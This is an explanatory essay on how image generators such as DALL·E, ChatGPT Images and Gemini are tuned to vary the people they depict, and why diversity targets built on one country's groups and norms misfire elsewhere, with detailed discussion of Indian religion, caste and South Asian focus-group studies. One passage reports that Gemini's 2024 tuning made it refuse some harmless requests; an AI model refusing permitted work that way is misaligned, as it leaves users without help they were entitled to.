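# Do diversity targets for AI-generated images carry over between cultures?

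## How image generators are made to vary the people they show

An image generator, or text-to-image model, is a computer system that produces pictures from a written request, called a prompt. Well-known ones include OpenAI's DALL·E series and its successor, ChatGPT Images, and Google's Nano Banana models, which are part of its Gemini family. A prompt never specifies everything in a picture, so the system has to supply the rest. For example, the prompt "a firefighter" gives an occupation but not the firefighter's gender, age or ethnicity. A prompt like this, which mentions a person without giving such traits, is called an underspecified prompt.

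Without correction, image generators tend to show the same kind of person repeatedly. Developers have been correcting for this since 2022. Any correction requires deciding which groups to count and what mix to aim for, and people in different places have good reason to decide differently.

### Why the same kind of person keeps appearing

Developers train an image generator on a huge collection of captioned pictures, mostly from the web. Many systems of 2022 and 2023 were diffusion models. During training, the developer gradually adds random noise to each picture until only noise remains, and the model learns to reverse the process. To make a new picture, the model starts from noise and removes a little at a time, and the prompt steers each step towards the kind of picture that had similar captions in training. The generator that OpenAI built into its GPT-4o model in 2025 is autoregressive,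 which means it builds the image in sequence, predicting each piece from the pieces before it, much as a chatbot produces text. Some newer designs are trade secrets. OpenAI declined to disclose how ChatGPT Images 2.0 works, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws*.

The repetition arises in much the same way under either design. If most of the training pictures captioned "doctor" show white men, a white man is the most probable result each time somebody asks for a doctor. And if the system makes each picture separately, getting nine white doctors in a row doesn't make the tenth more likely to look different.

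The slant of the web explains only part of the bias in image generators. *Stable Bias*, a 2023 paper by Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, points to other sources. Developers filter the raw collection for pictures that are attractive or safe for work, and these filters are biased too. Many systems also rely on CLIP, a model that links text with images and carries associations from its own training. When OpenAI removed explicit pictures from the training data for DALL·E 2, the bias got worse. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), which describes the model's testing and risks, gives a likely reason. Women were over-represented among the sexual images that the filters caught, so a strict filter removed a disproportionate number of women from the training data. OpenAI loosened its broad filters for DALL·E 3.

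Generated images can exaggerate the imbalances in a society. Luccioni and colleagues had three generators make portraits for 146 occupations from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, then captioned the pictures with software and counted the words for men and women. Women held 47% of the jobs in the official statistics. Among captions that mentioned a gender, women accounted for 38% with version 1.4 of Stable Diffusion, an openly available generator, 33% with version 2, and 20% with DALL·E 2. The team acknowledged that captioning software has its own biases, but a second tool that answered questions about each picture gave nearly the same figures.

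### What a diversity target consists of

A diversity target is a rule for who should appear across many images, since a portrait of one firefighter cannot be diverse by itself. The rule consists of a list of groups, a desired share for each group, and the conditions under which it applies.

One list of racial categories that OpenAI has used is White, Black, East Asian, Indian, Latino, Middle Eastern, and Southeast Asian. A developer can compare each category's share of the images with its share of a reference population, such as the world, a country, or the members of a profession, or can aim for equal shares instead. The developer also specifies when the rule applies, so that the system should vary the person when a user asks for "a teacher" but follow the request when the user asks for "a Black teacher".

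How the list divides people into groups affects how often they appear, even when the rule for setting shares stays the same. Under equal shares, each of the seven groups above gets one seventh of the pictures, so East Asian, Indian and Southeast Asian people together get three sevenths. If the list merges those three into a single group called "Asian", they get only one fifth.

### Where a developer can impose a target

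Developers can intervene earliest in the training data, by adding pictures of under-represented people or by changing the filters, as OpenAI did for DALL·E 3. This addresses the cause of the imbalance, but it is slow and imprecise because the same data affects everything else the model generates.

Fine-tuning follows the initial training. The developer trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, or rewards it for outputs that reviewers prefer. OpenAI announced in 2025 that it would use more diverse examples at this stage.

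Developers can also leave the trained model unchanged and intervene while it generates an image. In a diffusion model, a second program can assess the half-finished picture and push the next steps towards or away from some feature. OpenAI used this kind of guidance in DALL·E 3 against unwanted sexual content. When a classifier flagged an image, the system ran the prompt again and used a classifier to steer the new attempt away from such content. Researchers have tried guidance on Stable Diffusion to make its pictures of people more representative, though Luccioni and colleagues thought it unclear how far such methods generalise.

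Prompt revision requires no change to the image model. A language model rewrites the user's request before the image model receives it, so that "a portrait of a veterinarian" becomes several more detailed descriptions, each with a particular person in it. DALL·E 3 worked this way inside ChatGPT. OpenAI scored several versions of the rewriting step against its own guidelines, and the scores are meaningful only for comparing those versions. The basic version scored 60.8. Better instructions to ChatGPT raised the score to 64.0, and a second rewriting by another language model raised it to 77.1. OpenAI launched the version that scored 64.0 because the second rewriting added time and complexity.

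Prompt revision works through words, so the groups it varies are the ones the language model names when it describes people. The added words can also change other parts of the image. In one of OpenAI's examples, adding "Japanese" to a description of an elderly man in a park changed the scenery behind him. In another, a user's request about tiny potato kings came back with a middle-aged Filipino man and a freckled young white woman standing among the potato citizens.

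### The first attempts, 2022 to 2024

The fault that produced the potato kings caused real trouble for Google within a few months. The story begins in July 2022, when OpenAI announced a technique to make DALL·E 2's images of people "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population". DALL·E 2 was still in a limited preview, and early users had flagged biased pictures. The technique had all three parts of a target, at least in outline: the traits were race and gender, the reference population was the world, and the rule applied when a prompt described a person without specifying either trait.

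OpenAI reported that users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. That is a large change in impressions but weak evidence about the stated aim, because viewers can find a set of images diverse even when it differs greatly from the world's population. OpenAI published no shares for any group and did not describe the users. Luccioni and colleagues began their comparison in early 2023, months after the change, and DALL·E 2 still produced the fewest women of the three generators. Either the version they used did not include the technique, or the technique did little to change the gender balance in images of people at work.

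OpenAI was more cautious with DALL·E 3 in October 2023. Images from its early trial had mostly shown people who looked white, young and female, and the company also noticed a tendency towards a Western point of view. It tuned the prompt revision to describe more varied people, but acknowledged that the results might not match the population of "every, or even any, specific culture or geographic region". OpenAI no longer named the world's population as its standard, and it didn't set a definite new one.

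In February 2024 Google launched a feature for generating images of people in its Gemini app, then paused it about three weeks later after users shared images that showed Nazi-era German soldiers and the American founding fathers as people of various ethnicities. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) wrote that Google's users live all over the world, and that someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog may well want to see a range of people. But the tuning that produced this range "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". He wrote that the model had also become so cautious that it refused some harmless requests.

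Over-diversification means varying people's traits when the request or the historical facts have already fixed them. Of the three parts, the rule for when the target applies had failed. Raghavan did not say which groups Google counted or what shares it wanted, and most of the public argument was not about those other two parts either.

### What the companies publish now

OpenAI's fullest recent statement on the subject is its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), which covers the image generator it released that March. OpenAI ran underspecified prompts such as "a doctor" and "a happy person" and classified the people who appeared. For prompts about one individual, 67% were classified as White, 19% Black, 5% Latino, 5% Middle Eastern, 2% East Asian, 2% Indian and none Southeast Asian. In the same test, 90% of the people DALL·E 3 produced were White, so its prompt revision evidently did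 little to vary them, at least for these prompts.

Of the individuals the new model drew, 79% were male, compared with 86% for DALL·E 3. In 2023, however, OpenAI had described DALL·E 3's default as female. That description was based on trial users' requests, while the 2025 test used a prepared set of prompts. The difference in prompts probably explains the reversal, so general claims such as "this model draws mostly women" should be treated with caution.

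OpenAI also reported two measures of variety within the results for a single prompt. It repeated each prompt 20 times and counted how often more than one gender turned up. For individuals this happened with 46% of prompts, so the other 54% returned the same gender all 20 times. The other measure is Shannon entropy, which captures how evenly a set of pictures spreads over the groups on a list. If *p* is each group's share and *k* is the number of groups, a version that runs from 0 to 1 is

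−Σ *p* log *p* ÷ log *k*

The entropy score equals 0 when everyone belongs to one group and 1 when all groups are equally common. A pool of people that is 79% male and 21% female has an entropy of about 0.74, but OpenAI's figure for gender was 0.27. The lower figure makes sense if OpenAI measured each prompt separately and averaged the results, because much of the mix in the pool would then come from some prompts producing nearly all men and others nearly all women. Overall shares can therefore become more balanced while the images for each occupation remain stereotyped.

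OpenAI named higher entropy as a key metric of progress on gender. Entropy is highest when every group on the list has an equal share, so anyone trying to raise it is in effect treating equal shares as a target. OpenAI also wrote, however, that its data does not imply a single "correct" balance.

The addendum also reports a test for over-diversification. OpenAI used prompts that it took to have a fixed answer, including "The founding fathers" and "A stereotypical Indian person", and measured how often the people shown matched its expectations. DALL·E 3 scored 92% and the new model 97%. The test makes sense for the founding fathers, but the Indian example is stranger because OpenAI expected no variation at all. A list with a single entry for "Indian" can't capture differences among Indians, even those that would be obvious to a viewer in Delhi or Chennai.

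OpenAI said that it eventually wants underspecified prompts to produce images "more localized to any one user's particular location". Adobe's Firefly generator already uses location to some extent.

The company has published little on the subject since. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) and *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September) deal with blocking harmful pictures. The newer card has results for sexual content, hate, violence, extremism, self-harm and several other categories. Neither card has a section or a figure on who appears when the prompt doesn't specify. OpenAI may well have continued the tuning without announcing it. Version 2.0 introduced a thinking mode, which can search the web, reason about a basic prompt and produce several images from it. This mode could in principle plan variety across a set of images, but OpenAI does not say in either card whether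 it does.

Google publishes even less detail. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, says on its product page for Nano Banana 2 that it runs evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad outputs) on "representation", but gives no target or results. The model's technical name is Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, and its model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), promises "historically accurate scenes", a phrase that recalls Gemini's historically inaccurate images of February 2024. The card lists the stages at which Google acts on safety, including dataset filtering, fine-tuning and filters in the finished product. Neither this card nor Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026), the card for a smaller model released in June, sets a goal for who should appear. Both cards predate the one for Nano Banana 2.1, which is dated October in Google DeepMind's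 index, *Model cards*.

The two companies have said much more about when a generator should vary people than about what mix it should aim for. OpenAI first used the world's population as its standard, then said there was no correct balance, with the eventual goal of taking the user's location into account. A set of portraits that is 2% Indian and 2% East Asian is far from the world's make-up, since India and China together hold about a third of humanity, even though it is more varied than what came before. Outside researchers also have to choose a standard. Luccioni and colleagues started their list of ethnicities from the US census and compared occupations with US labour statistics, and they acknowledged that this grounded their work in a North American context. A viewer in Lagos or Seoul might count different groups and expect different proportions.

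## Why the same pictures are diverse in one country and show the majority in another

Calling a set of pictures diverse, like setting a diversity target, requires choosing which groups to count and, for most purposes, which population to compare the pictures with. People in the same society can often leave both choices unstated, but the choices start to matter when the pictures are used in another country.

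Even with ordinary objects, people judge diversity badly until they are told which differences to look for. In *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025) showed raters two sets of images side by side and asked which was more diverse. The team had built the sets to vary in a particular attribute, such as the material of a chair, or only in some other way, so it knew which answer to expect. With four pictures in each set, raters who hadn't been told the attribute gave the expected answer 30.0% of the time, about the same as guessing. Raters who knew the attribute did so 82.5% of the time. The first group could see kinds of variety that the team wasn't counting, so they probably weren't careless.

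Raters could still miss differences when they knew which attribute to look for. The team had labelled one set of chairs diverse, but every rater counted only three or four types in it, apparently because metal, iron and aluminium chairs looked alike. Similarly, a viewer who has never needed to tell a Tamil wedding from a Punjabi one may see ten quite different pictures simply as Indian weddings.

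### Three meanings of "diverse"

The word "diverse" covers at least three ideas. *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* (Steel, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes them using the example of Vaisakhi, a harvest and New Year festival that Sikhs celebrate every April. The 2017 street festival in Vancouver drew about 50,000 people, most of them Sikhs. Whether that crowd was diverse depends on which idea of diversity is used.

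Under the egalitarian concept, a group is more diverse the more evenly its members are spread across a list of categories. When sorted by religion, the Vancouver crowd had close to the minimum diversity because nearly everyone fell into one category.

On the representative concept, a group is diverse to the extent that its make-up matches that of a reference population. For example, if the reference population is North American Sikhs, a crowd is diverse when the main Sikh sects of North America are present in proportion to their size.

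Under the normic concept, a group is more diverse when fewer of its members belong to the category that people in some reference population treat as the norm. In Canada, Christians can serve as the norm for religion, and by that standard a festival full of Sikhs was very diverse.

The normic concept has some odd consequences. A set in which everyone belongs to the same group can get the highest possible diversity score, as long as that group isn't the norm. A single person can be "diverse", as in the phrase "a diverse candidate", which makes no sense on the egalitarian concept. The norm also need not be the largest group, since men can still be the norm in a patriarchal society with slightly more women than men. The norm also varies by place. Steel and colleagues cite research on nursing students abroad in which a British student counts as culturally diverse in Sweden, as does a Swedish student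 in Britain.

A small numerical example from Fazelpour and De-Arteaga (2021), in *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems*, shows how far the concepts can diverge. Take a population with four ethnic groups, A, B, C and D, in shares of 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%. Group A has long held most of the power, and D has long been excluded from it. Compare two committees:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
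| Population | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| First committee | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Second committee | 0% | 20% | 20% | 60% |

An egalitarian measure gives the two committees the same score because it depends only on the sizes of the shares, not on which group holds each one. A normic measure with A as the norm gives the second a much higher score. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga suggest that the second might also be more diverse in the representative sense, but the first is closer to the population. Matching the population would require replacing a fifth of the first committee and two fifths of the second.

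People who prefer different concepts usually have different purposes. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga connect equal shares with equal participation, matching a population with representative democracy, and departure from a norm with social justice. They apply all three to image search. Someone who expects a search engine to mirror the world will want results for "surgeon" to match the profession. Someone who expects it to work more like a dictionary will object if the results are mostly men, because being a man isn't part of the definition of a surgeon. A third person may want the results to give extra weight to groups that the profession has shut out, because search results influence what people believe about surgeons.

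Developers of image generators face the same choice, and they haven't always made it the same way. In 2022 OpenAI aimed to reflect the world's population, which is a representative goal, but the entropy score it adopted as a metric in 2025 is egalitarian.

### Diversity and power

In *Diversity and Inclusion Metrics in Subset Selection*, Mitchell, Baker and colleagues at Google (2020) draw different distinctions for systems that choose a few items from a large pool, such as image search. They use "heterogeneity" for variety of any kind, such as many shirt colours in a set of portraits, and "diversity" only for variety in traits that go with differences in social power, such as gender and race. They use "inclusion" for how well a set represents a particular user.

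To score diversity, a designer sets a lower and an upper bound on each trait's share of the images. The system scores how well each actual share fits its bounds, then combines these scores, for example by averaging them or taking the lowest. Taking the lowest makes the overall score depend on the trait whose share fits its bounds worst.

Fazelpour and De-Arteaga describe this as a rare example of a normic measure, but it becomes normic only when the designer sets higher minimums for groups with less power. A designer can also use the formula to obtain equal shares, by giving every group the same bounds, or to match a population, by copying the bounds from a census. Mitchell and colleagues leave the choice of bounds to experts in the field and a broad range of users, so the formula doesn't identify which groups lack power in a given country.

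Inclusion scores run from −1 to 1. A score near −1 means the user finds the picture stereotypical, near 0 that she sees little of herself in it, and near 1 that it represents her well. In an online survey with 491 valid responses, Mitchell and colleagues asked people to compare sets of stock photographs of eight occupations. Men tended to rate the sets that were diverse but not inclusive as more inclusive than diverse, while women rated them about equally on both. The survey compared raters by gender rather than by country, so it supports only the general point that a viewer's identity affects the judgement.

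### Ten pictures in London and Delhi

Suppose an advertising agency in London and another in Delhi want to use the same ten generated pictures, each showing a North Indian Hindu family. The local majority is the group that is dominant in numbers or standing in a given place. In London that group is white, so all ten pictures show people outside it. In Delhi it is Hindu and North Indian, so none of them do. The same pictures therefore get the maximum normic score in London and a score of zero in Delhi.

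The other two concepts don't produce this reversal when the ten pictures are judged on their own. The pictures show no variety of religion or region, so they score low on an egalitarian measure in both cities. They also score low on a representative measure in both, since Delhi also has Muslims, Sikhs, Christians and many people with roots elsewhere in India. Anyone who praises the ten pictures in London for their diversity is therefore relying on the normic concept.

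New pictures usually become part of a larger collection, and then all three concepts can give different results in the two cities. If the London agency already has ninety pictures of white families, the ten new ones make its collection more even and bring it closer to the city's population, which includes many Indian residents. If the Delhi agency already has ninety pictures of North Indian Hindu families, the new ones leave its collection just as uniform as before.

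Inclusion can differ between people in the same city, so knowing the city isn't enough to predict how an individual will respond. A North Indian Hindu woman in Delhi may feel well represented by the ten pictures, even though they add no diversity there, while her Muslim neighbour may see little of her own family in them. Two Londoners of Indian descent can differ in the same way.

### What an entropy score measures

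Researchers who compare image generators often use Shannon entropy, as OpenAI did in 2025. Claude Shannon introduced it in 1948 as a measure of uncertainty. Without the division that puts scores on a scale from 0 to 1, and with *p* again standing for each group's share, the formula is

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

The result is in bits when the logarithms are to base 2. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* (2026) illustrates the measure with a city that has six equally likely kinds of weather, which gives an entropy of about 2.6 bits.

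If a hundred pictures of people are split equally among "African", "East Asian", "Indian" and "Western", each group's share is 0.25. Since log₂ 0.25 is −2, each group contributes 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 bits. The four contributions add up to 2 bits, the highest possible score for a list of four groups.

If the 25 Indian pictures all show upper-caste Hindus from North India, their entropy is 0 bits when they are measured separately by Indian religion, caste or region. (Castes are hereditary social groups that differ in status.) One group has a share of 1, every other group has a share of 0, and log₂ 1 is 0. This is plausible because in *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023), South Asian participants saw upper-caste, North Indian subjects as the default in generated pictures of India.

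The four-group score doesn't change when the religious mix of the Indian pictures does. Splitting "Indian" into seven religious groups, with the other three categories unchanged, gives an entropy equal to the original 2 bits plus a quarter of the entropy within the Indian pictures, because they make up a quarter of the set. If all 25 Indian pictures show Hindus, the total stays at 2 bits. If they are spread as evenly as possible over the seven groups, the total rises to about 2.7 bits, while the four-group score is still 2.

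Conversely, a publisher in India could commission pictures split evenly among the seven religious groups, which would get the maximum score on that list, about 2.8 bits. On the four-group list, the same pictures would score 0 because they would all count as "Indian". Someone who used only the four-group list might recommend removing most of them to increase diversity.

Lists much like this one are in current use. *A Framework for Benchmarking Fairness-Utility Trade-offs in Text-to-Image Models via Pareto Frontiers* (2025) scores generators by entropy over four ethnic groups: Asian, Black, Indian and White. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) crosses the same four with two genders and scores the people within each picture. On that measure a Sikh man and a Muslim man standing side by side count as no variety at all if the software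 classes both as Indian. (Where such lists come from is a subject in its own right.)

Entropy measures exactly how close the shares are to equal. *KG-FairDiff* (2026), which proposes a way of rewriting prompts, includes a short proof that an entropy score equals the maximum for the list minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from equal shares. This divergence is a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

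The proof also converts entropy into an effective number of groups, which is easier to interpret but depends just as much on the list. For an entropy of *H* bits, this number is 2 to the power of *H*. The hundred pictures have an effective number of four on the first list, and the 25 Indian pictures have an effective number of one on the second. *GeoDiv* (2026) takes the same conversion from biodiversity research, where it gives an effective number of species.

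The same difficulty arises with text and with measures other than entropy. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) points out that "Man bites dog" closely resembles "Dog bites man" in grammar but not in meaning, so anyone measuring diversity has to specify which kind of similarity they mean.

### What the Indian census adds

A list that suits India would be quite different from the four-group one. The Census of India's *Population by religious community, India* lists six communities and one category for all other religions. In 2011, the population was 79.8% Hindu, 14.2% Muslim, 2.3% Christian, 1.7% Sikh, 0.7% Buddhist and 0.4% Jain, with 0.7% in other religions, according to the Indian newspaper Madhyamam's report on the census results. These figures are old, but Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, found that the country's religious composition had been fairly stable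 since 1951.

India's 2011 census counted 16.6% of the population in the Scheduled Castes, the official category for Dalits, whom other castes once treated as untouchable. It counted 8.6% in the Scheduled Tribes, the category for many indigenous communities. It did not divide the remaining three quarters by caste, so it gives no figure for the upper castes, but most estimates make them a minority. They are nevertheless the norm in much of Indian public life, as men are in the patriarchal society that Steel and colleagues imagined. A developer who looked only for the largest group could therefore overlook the upper castes' dominance.

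If 25 pictures matched India's census, about 20 would show Hindus, three or four would show Muslims, and one or two would show everyone else. About four of the people would be from the Scheduled Castes and two from the Scheduled Tribes. The set would be representative but not very even. Its entropy by religion would be about 1.0 bits out of a possible 2.8, the same as for two equally common religions. Maximizing entropy would instead require showing Jains in one picture in seven, about 36 times their share of the population.

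Ten pictures of Hindu families are weak evidence that a generator has a religious bias, because ten Indians picked at random would all be Hindu about one time in ten. With 25 pictures, the probability falls to about 1 in 280. If the pictures also share a caste status and a region, chance becomes a much less plausible explanation.

India as a whole is only one possible reference population. The census table also gives figures for states, districts and towns, and the local majority varies. Sikhs are 1.7% of Indians but more than half of the people in Punjab. A picture of a Sikh family departs from the religious norm in Vancouver and Delhi, but not in Amritsar.

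### A norm from somewhere else

A developer in a white-majority country may think of diversity mainly as showing fewer white people. This is a normic target with "white" as the norm, and it can be sensible in that country. In India it is almost useless, because a set of images showing only upper-caste Hindus meets it as well as a set showing only Dalits. The target doesn't distinguish people who are usually shown from those who are usually left out.

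The failure is worse if the developer sets minimum shares for particular groups, as Mitchell and colleagues' measure allows. A minimum share for "Indian" people protects a minority in Britain, but in pictures for Indian users it can be met entirely by showing the group that already dominates. In China, a minimum share for "East Asian" people could likewise be met by showing only Han Chinese, who make up more than nine tenths of the population.

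Borrowing another country's reference population causes a related problem. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026), researchers told language models to write image prompts that match US Census Bureau figures: 57.46% non-Hispanic white, 20.02% Hispanic or Latino, 12.63% non-Hispanic Black, 6.49% non-Hispanic Asian, and the rest "Others". They were testing whether the models could follow a set of probabilities, and American figures suit that purpose as well as any. As a worldwide default, however, these figures would put most people in Asia, the most populous continent, into a category that gets less than 7% of the pictures. They would also leave the mix within that category to chance or to the generator's tendencies.

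### Whether the pictures still correct an imbalance

A defender of the 25 uniform pictures could reasonably reply that if Indians seldom appear in the world's images, even a narrow selection of them helps correct that, and that it seems perverse to complain that the correction is imperfect.

Good evidence supports the first part of that reply. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) examined three large collections of captioned pictures that developers use for training. They took English captions for twenty common subjects, such as houses, roads and wedding dresses, and used a language model to work out the country from any place a caption mentioned. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0% of the pictures they could place. In one of the collections, Asia accounted for 16.7%, although nearly three fifths of the world's people live there.

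The study is limited in what it can show about people because more than half of the captions gave no location and the subjects were mostly things and landscapes. OpenAI's 2025 test gives more direct evidence. Only 2% of the individuals its generator drew were classed as Indian, so more pictures of Indians would clearly have been an improvement if the standard is the world's population.

But the premise may not hold for every generator. Basu and colleagues also describe earlier research in which Stable Diffusion over-represented India, along with the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, when prompts asked for ordinary objects without naming a country. A developer therefore can't infer from the scarcity of Asia in the training data that India is scarce in a generator's output, and has to count how often India appears, with separate counts for people and houses.

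More pictures of a country do not necessarily bring more variety. In the largest collection they studied in detail, Basu and colleagues found only a moderate correlation, 0.54 on average, between how often a country appeared and how varied its pictures were. Norway appeared more often than Mexico, but most of its pictures showed mountains, scenery and bridges, while the Mexican ones covered a wider range of subjects.

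So the defender and the critic can both be right. The defender compares the pictures with the world, where Indians are under-represented, while the critic compares them with India, where the people shown belong to the group that already dominates. Both claims hold if Indians are scarce in the collection and the added pictures come from the dominant group. The defender's claim fails if Indians are already common in the collection, and the critic's fails if the added pictures vary by religion, caste and region.

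Pakistani and Bangladeshi participants in *AI's Regimes of Representation* objected that generators used India as the default for all of South Asia. For them, more pictures of Indian families for the prompt "a South Asian family" would make the problem worse, even if those pictures brought the overall output closer to the makeup of the world's population.

Developers can often correct both imbalances, as the entropy calculation shows, and this weakens the reply. Varying the 25 Indian pictures leaves the four-group score at 2 bits and doesn't change the African, East Asian or Western pictures. Developers would still need to find suitable training pictures and people who can recognise the differences.

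When a set of pictures is small, matching the census conflicts with including every group. One Jain in every 250 pictures would match the census, so most sets of ten would contain none, and no set of ten can cover every combination of religion, caste and region. Steel and colleagues describe a workable compromise from a public consultation in British Columbia about storing human tissue for research. The organisers recruited roughly in proportion to the Canadian census, but reserved at least two places each for First Nations people and for people with genetic or chronic disabilities, because the subject could affect them disproportionately. A developer could do the same for pictures of Indians, using census shares for most groups and a minimum for a few. Somebody would still have to decide which groups get the minimum, because that can't be worked out from the census.

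## What generators show when a prompt names a country or region

A prompt that names a country, such as "a family in India", still leaves the generator to supply details such as religion, caste, region and income. A generator's cultural default is the culture or group it shows when the prompt doesn't specify one. Much of the detailed evidence about these defaults comes from India and its neighbours, though a large 2026 test adds countries as different as Finland, Egypt and Mexico.

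### Three ways to get a country wrong

Critics often run together three failures that are worth keeping apart.

The *wrong majority* means that the pictures show people from somewhere else instead of the people the user asked for, as when a prompt about Bangladesh returns Indian-looking soldiers. *Only the majority* means that the people belong to the place but repeatedly come from the same dominant group, as in the set of 25 upper-caste Hindus, which has an entropy of zero. A *stereotype* reduces the place to a few fixed features, such as dusty streets or snow, regardless of who is in the picture.

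The failures need different tests. One picture can be enough to reveal that a generator shows the wrong majority, but it takes a large set to reveal that it shows only the majority. Identifying a stereotype requires knowing how people in the place live. Fixing one failure can also cause another. If a developer adds rickshaws and rice fields to every prompt to stop Bangladeshis from looking Indian, the images will stereotype Bangladesh instead.

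### What South Asian viewers noticed

For *AI's Regimes of Representation*, Rida Qadri and three colleagues at Google Research held focus groups with 36 people, of whom 15 identified with Pakistan, 13 with India and eight with Bangladesh. Each person attended two 90-minute sessions with others from the same country. In the first session they discussed good and bad portrayals of their culture, and afterwards they suggested prompts. The researchers built 120 prompts from these suggestions and ran each one on two of four generators: DALL·E, Stable Diffusion, and Google's Imagen and Parti. In the second session each participant reviewed four images for each of four or five prompts.

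Generators sometimes defaulted wrongly to Western people and settings. "A photo of a house of worship" produced American-looking churches, and white figures appeared even in images of children eating street food in Varanasi. For Bangladeshis, the wrong default was more often Indian. A prompt about Bangladesh's Language Day, which honours people killed in 1952 while demanding recognition for Bengali, produced pictures with Hindi writing. A prompt about the country's war of independence produced men in turbans who looked more like Indian soldiers to one participant.

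Some of these mistakes probably happen because the generator hasn't learned what the name in the prompt refers to. It then draws whatever was common in its training pictures. For "Heer Ranjha", a famous love story set in rural Punjab, a generator drew a lone man dressed like a monarch. In *CuRe*, Rege, Nie and colleagues (2025) report the same problem with objects. A generator given the name "banku" and the country Ghana drew a man, and it drew something like the real dish only after the prompt explained that banku is a dumpling.

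Prompts such as "Indian women" and "Indian food" returned images that participants recognised as upper-caste and North Indian, and pictures of Indian houses of worship were mostly Hindu. The upper-caste images were not always North Indian. A Dalit participant objected that pictures of Indian dancers favoured upper-caste forms such as Bharatanatyam, which comes from the south.

Pakistani and Bangladeshi participants complained that generators used India to represent all of South Asia. This is again a failure to show anyone but the majority, since about seven in ten South Asians live in India. The Hindi writing generated for the Language Day prompt is a different failure, because that prompt could not have referred to India.

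Stereotypes appeared in every group's pictures. Pictures of a day in Peshawar showed a dusty street with a few rickshaws, without the city's old carved woodwork or its markets. In pictures of a political protest in Pakistan, every man wore a shalwar kameez (a long shirt over loose trousers) and most wore prayer caps. Pictures could misrepresent a minority even when the prompt named it. "Daily life of a Dalit person" produced scenes of dirt and hardship, and a Dalit family's Diwali looked like an upper-caste one.

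Qadri and colleagues explain the pattern with the cultural theorist Stuart Hall's term "regime of representation", which means the system of images and stories through which the media portray a group. Its influence comes from repetition. When most films, news pictures and postcards of India show slums, outsiders and some Indians come to see the country that way. Generators learn from those pictures and can produce any number of similar ones. The term also covers power inside a country, such as upper-caste Indians' long-standing control over how Indian media show Dalits.

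The explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it. Qadri and colleagues say they weren't auditing the generators statistically, and four pictures per prompt are too few for that. If a generator picked South Asians at random, all four would be Indian about one time in four. The participants all spoke English, 17 of the 36 were academic researchers, and the team did not recruit by caste or class. The study also used early generators.

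Participants' backgrounds also affected what they noticed. Only those from an oppressed caste described the Dalit stereotypes in depth, so a panel without Dalits might have reported no problem with caste. The Indian groups had less to say than the others about pictures of South Asia looking Indian.

In 2024, Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues published a similar study of India alone, *Do Generative AI Models Output Harm While Representing Non-western Cultures*. They held five focus groups with 25 people, only four of them from North India, and generated the pictures live with Stable Diffusion 2.1. Pictures of Indian festivals and weddings again looked Hindu and North Indian.

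The regional part of that finding is stronger than the religious part. India has so many Hindus that four Hindu pictures in a row would come up by chance about 40% of the time. North India has about 28% of the population by the team's figure, so four northern pictures in a row would come up by chance less than 1% of the time. The regional result does depend on participants being right about which festivals are northern.

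Rewording the prompt to avoid the stereotype also had little effect. "Indian people in Western attire" and "Indian women in suits" still produced mostly women in saris. "Indian woman from South Bombay", one of the richest districts in the country, produced much the same village women as "Indian woman". Ghosh and colleagues call this exoticism, which means exaggerating certain features of a culture at the expense of accurate detail.

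Participants also saw blends that belong to no real culture. An "Indian breakfast" combined dishes from several regions on one plate, and a dancer in the posture of Odissi, a dance form from eastern India, wore headgear they couldn't place. Such blends are a problem for measuring diversity by counting regions, because the plate would score as diverse even though it matches no region's breakfast.

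### Tests of caste

Caste is not visible in a photograph, so viewers infer it from names, clothes, work and surroundings, most of which also indicate wealth. Any claim that a generator defaults to showing upper-caste people therefore depends on how the researcher identified caste.

Ghosh (2024), in *Interpretations, Representations, and Stereotypes of Caste within Text-to-Image Generators*, tried to measure how closely default pictures of Indian people resemble pictures made with a caste in the prompt, without judging anybody's caste by eye. Ghosh, who was also lead author on the Indian focus-group study, made 100 pictures of "a person from India" with Stable Diffusion 2.1, then 100 more for each of several prompts that added a caste. CLIP, a model that links text with images, converted each picture into a list of numbers. Ghosh compared every default picture with every picture in each caste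 set, 10,000 pairs per set, and averaged the similarity scores, where 1 means identical. Ghosh then repeated the process with "at work" added to every prompt.

| Words added to the prompt | Similarity to the default person | Similarity to the default person at work |
|---|---|---|
| High-caste | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Brahmin | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Kshatriya | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Vaishya | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Low-caste | 0.63 | 0.53 |
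| Shudra | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Adivasi | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Dalit | 0.37 | 0.44 |

Adding an upper-caste label (Brahmin, Kshatriya or Vaishya) to the prompt barely changed the generated images, while adding "Shudra", which ranks below those castes, or "Adivasi", which refers to indigenous communities, changed them a lot. Scholars of caste call this pattern "castelessness", in which upper-caste people pass as simply Indian and only lower-caste people seem to have a caste.

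The scores don't quite prove that the default person is upper-caste. If Stable Diffusion had learned little about the word "Vaishya", adding it to the prompt would barely change the usual picture of an Indian person, and the similarity would be high for that reason. CLIP also compares whole pictures, not just the people in them. The prompt asked for one person, but 81% of the Dalit pictures showed a group, often apparently at a protest, and a group would score low against a portrait whoever was in it.

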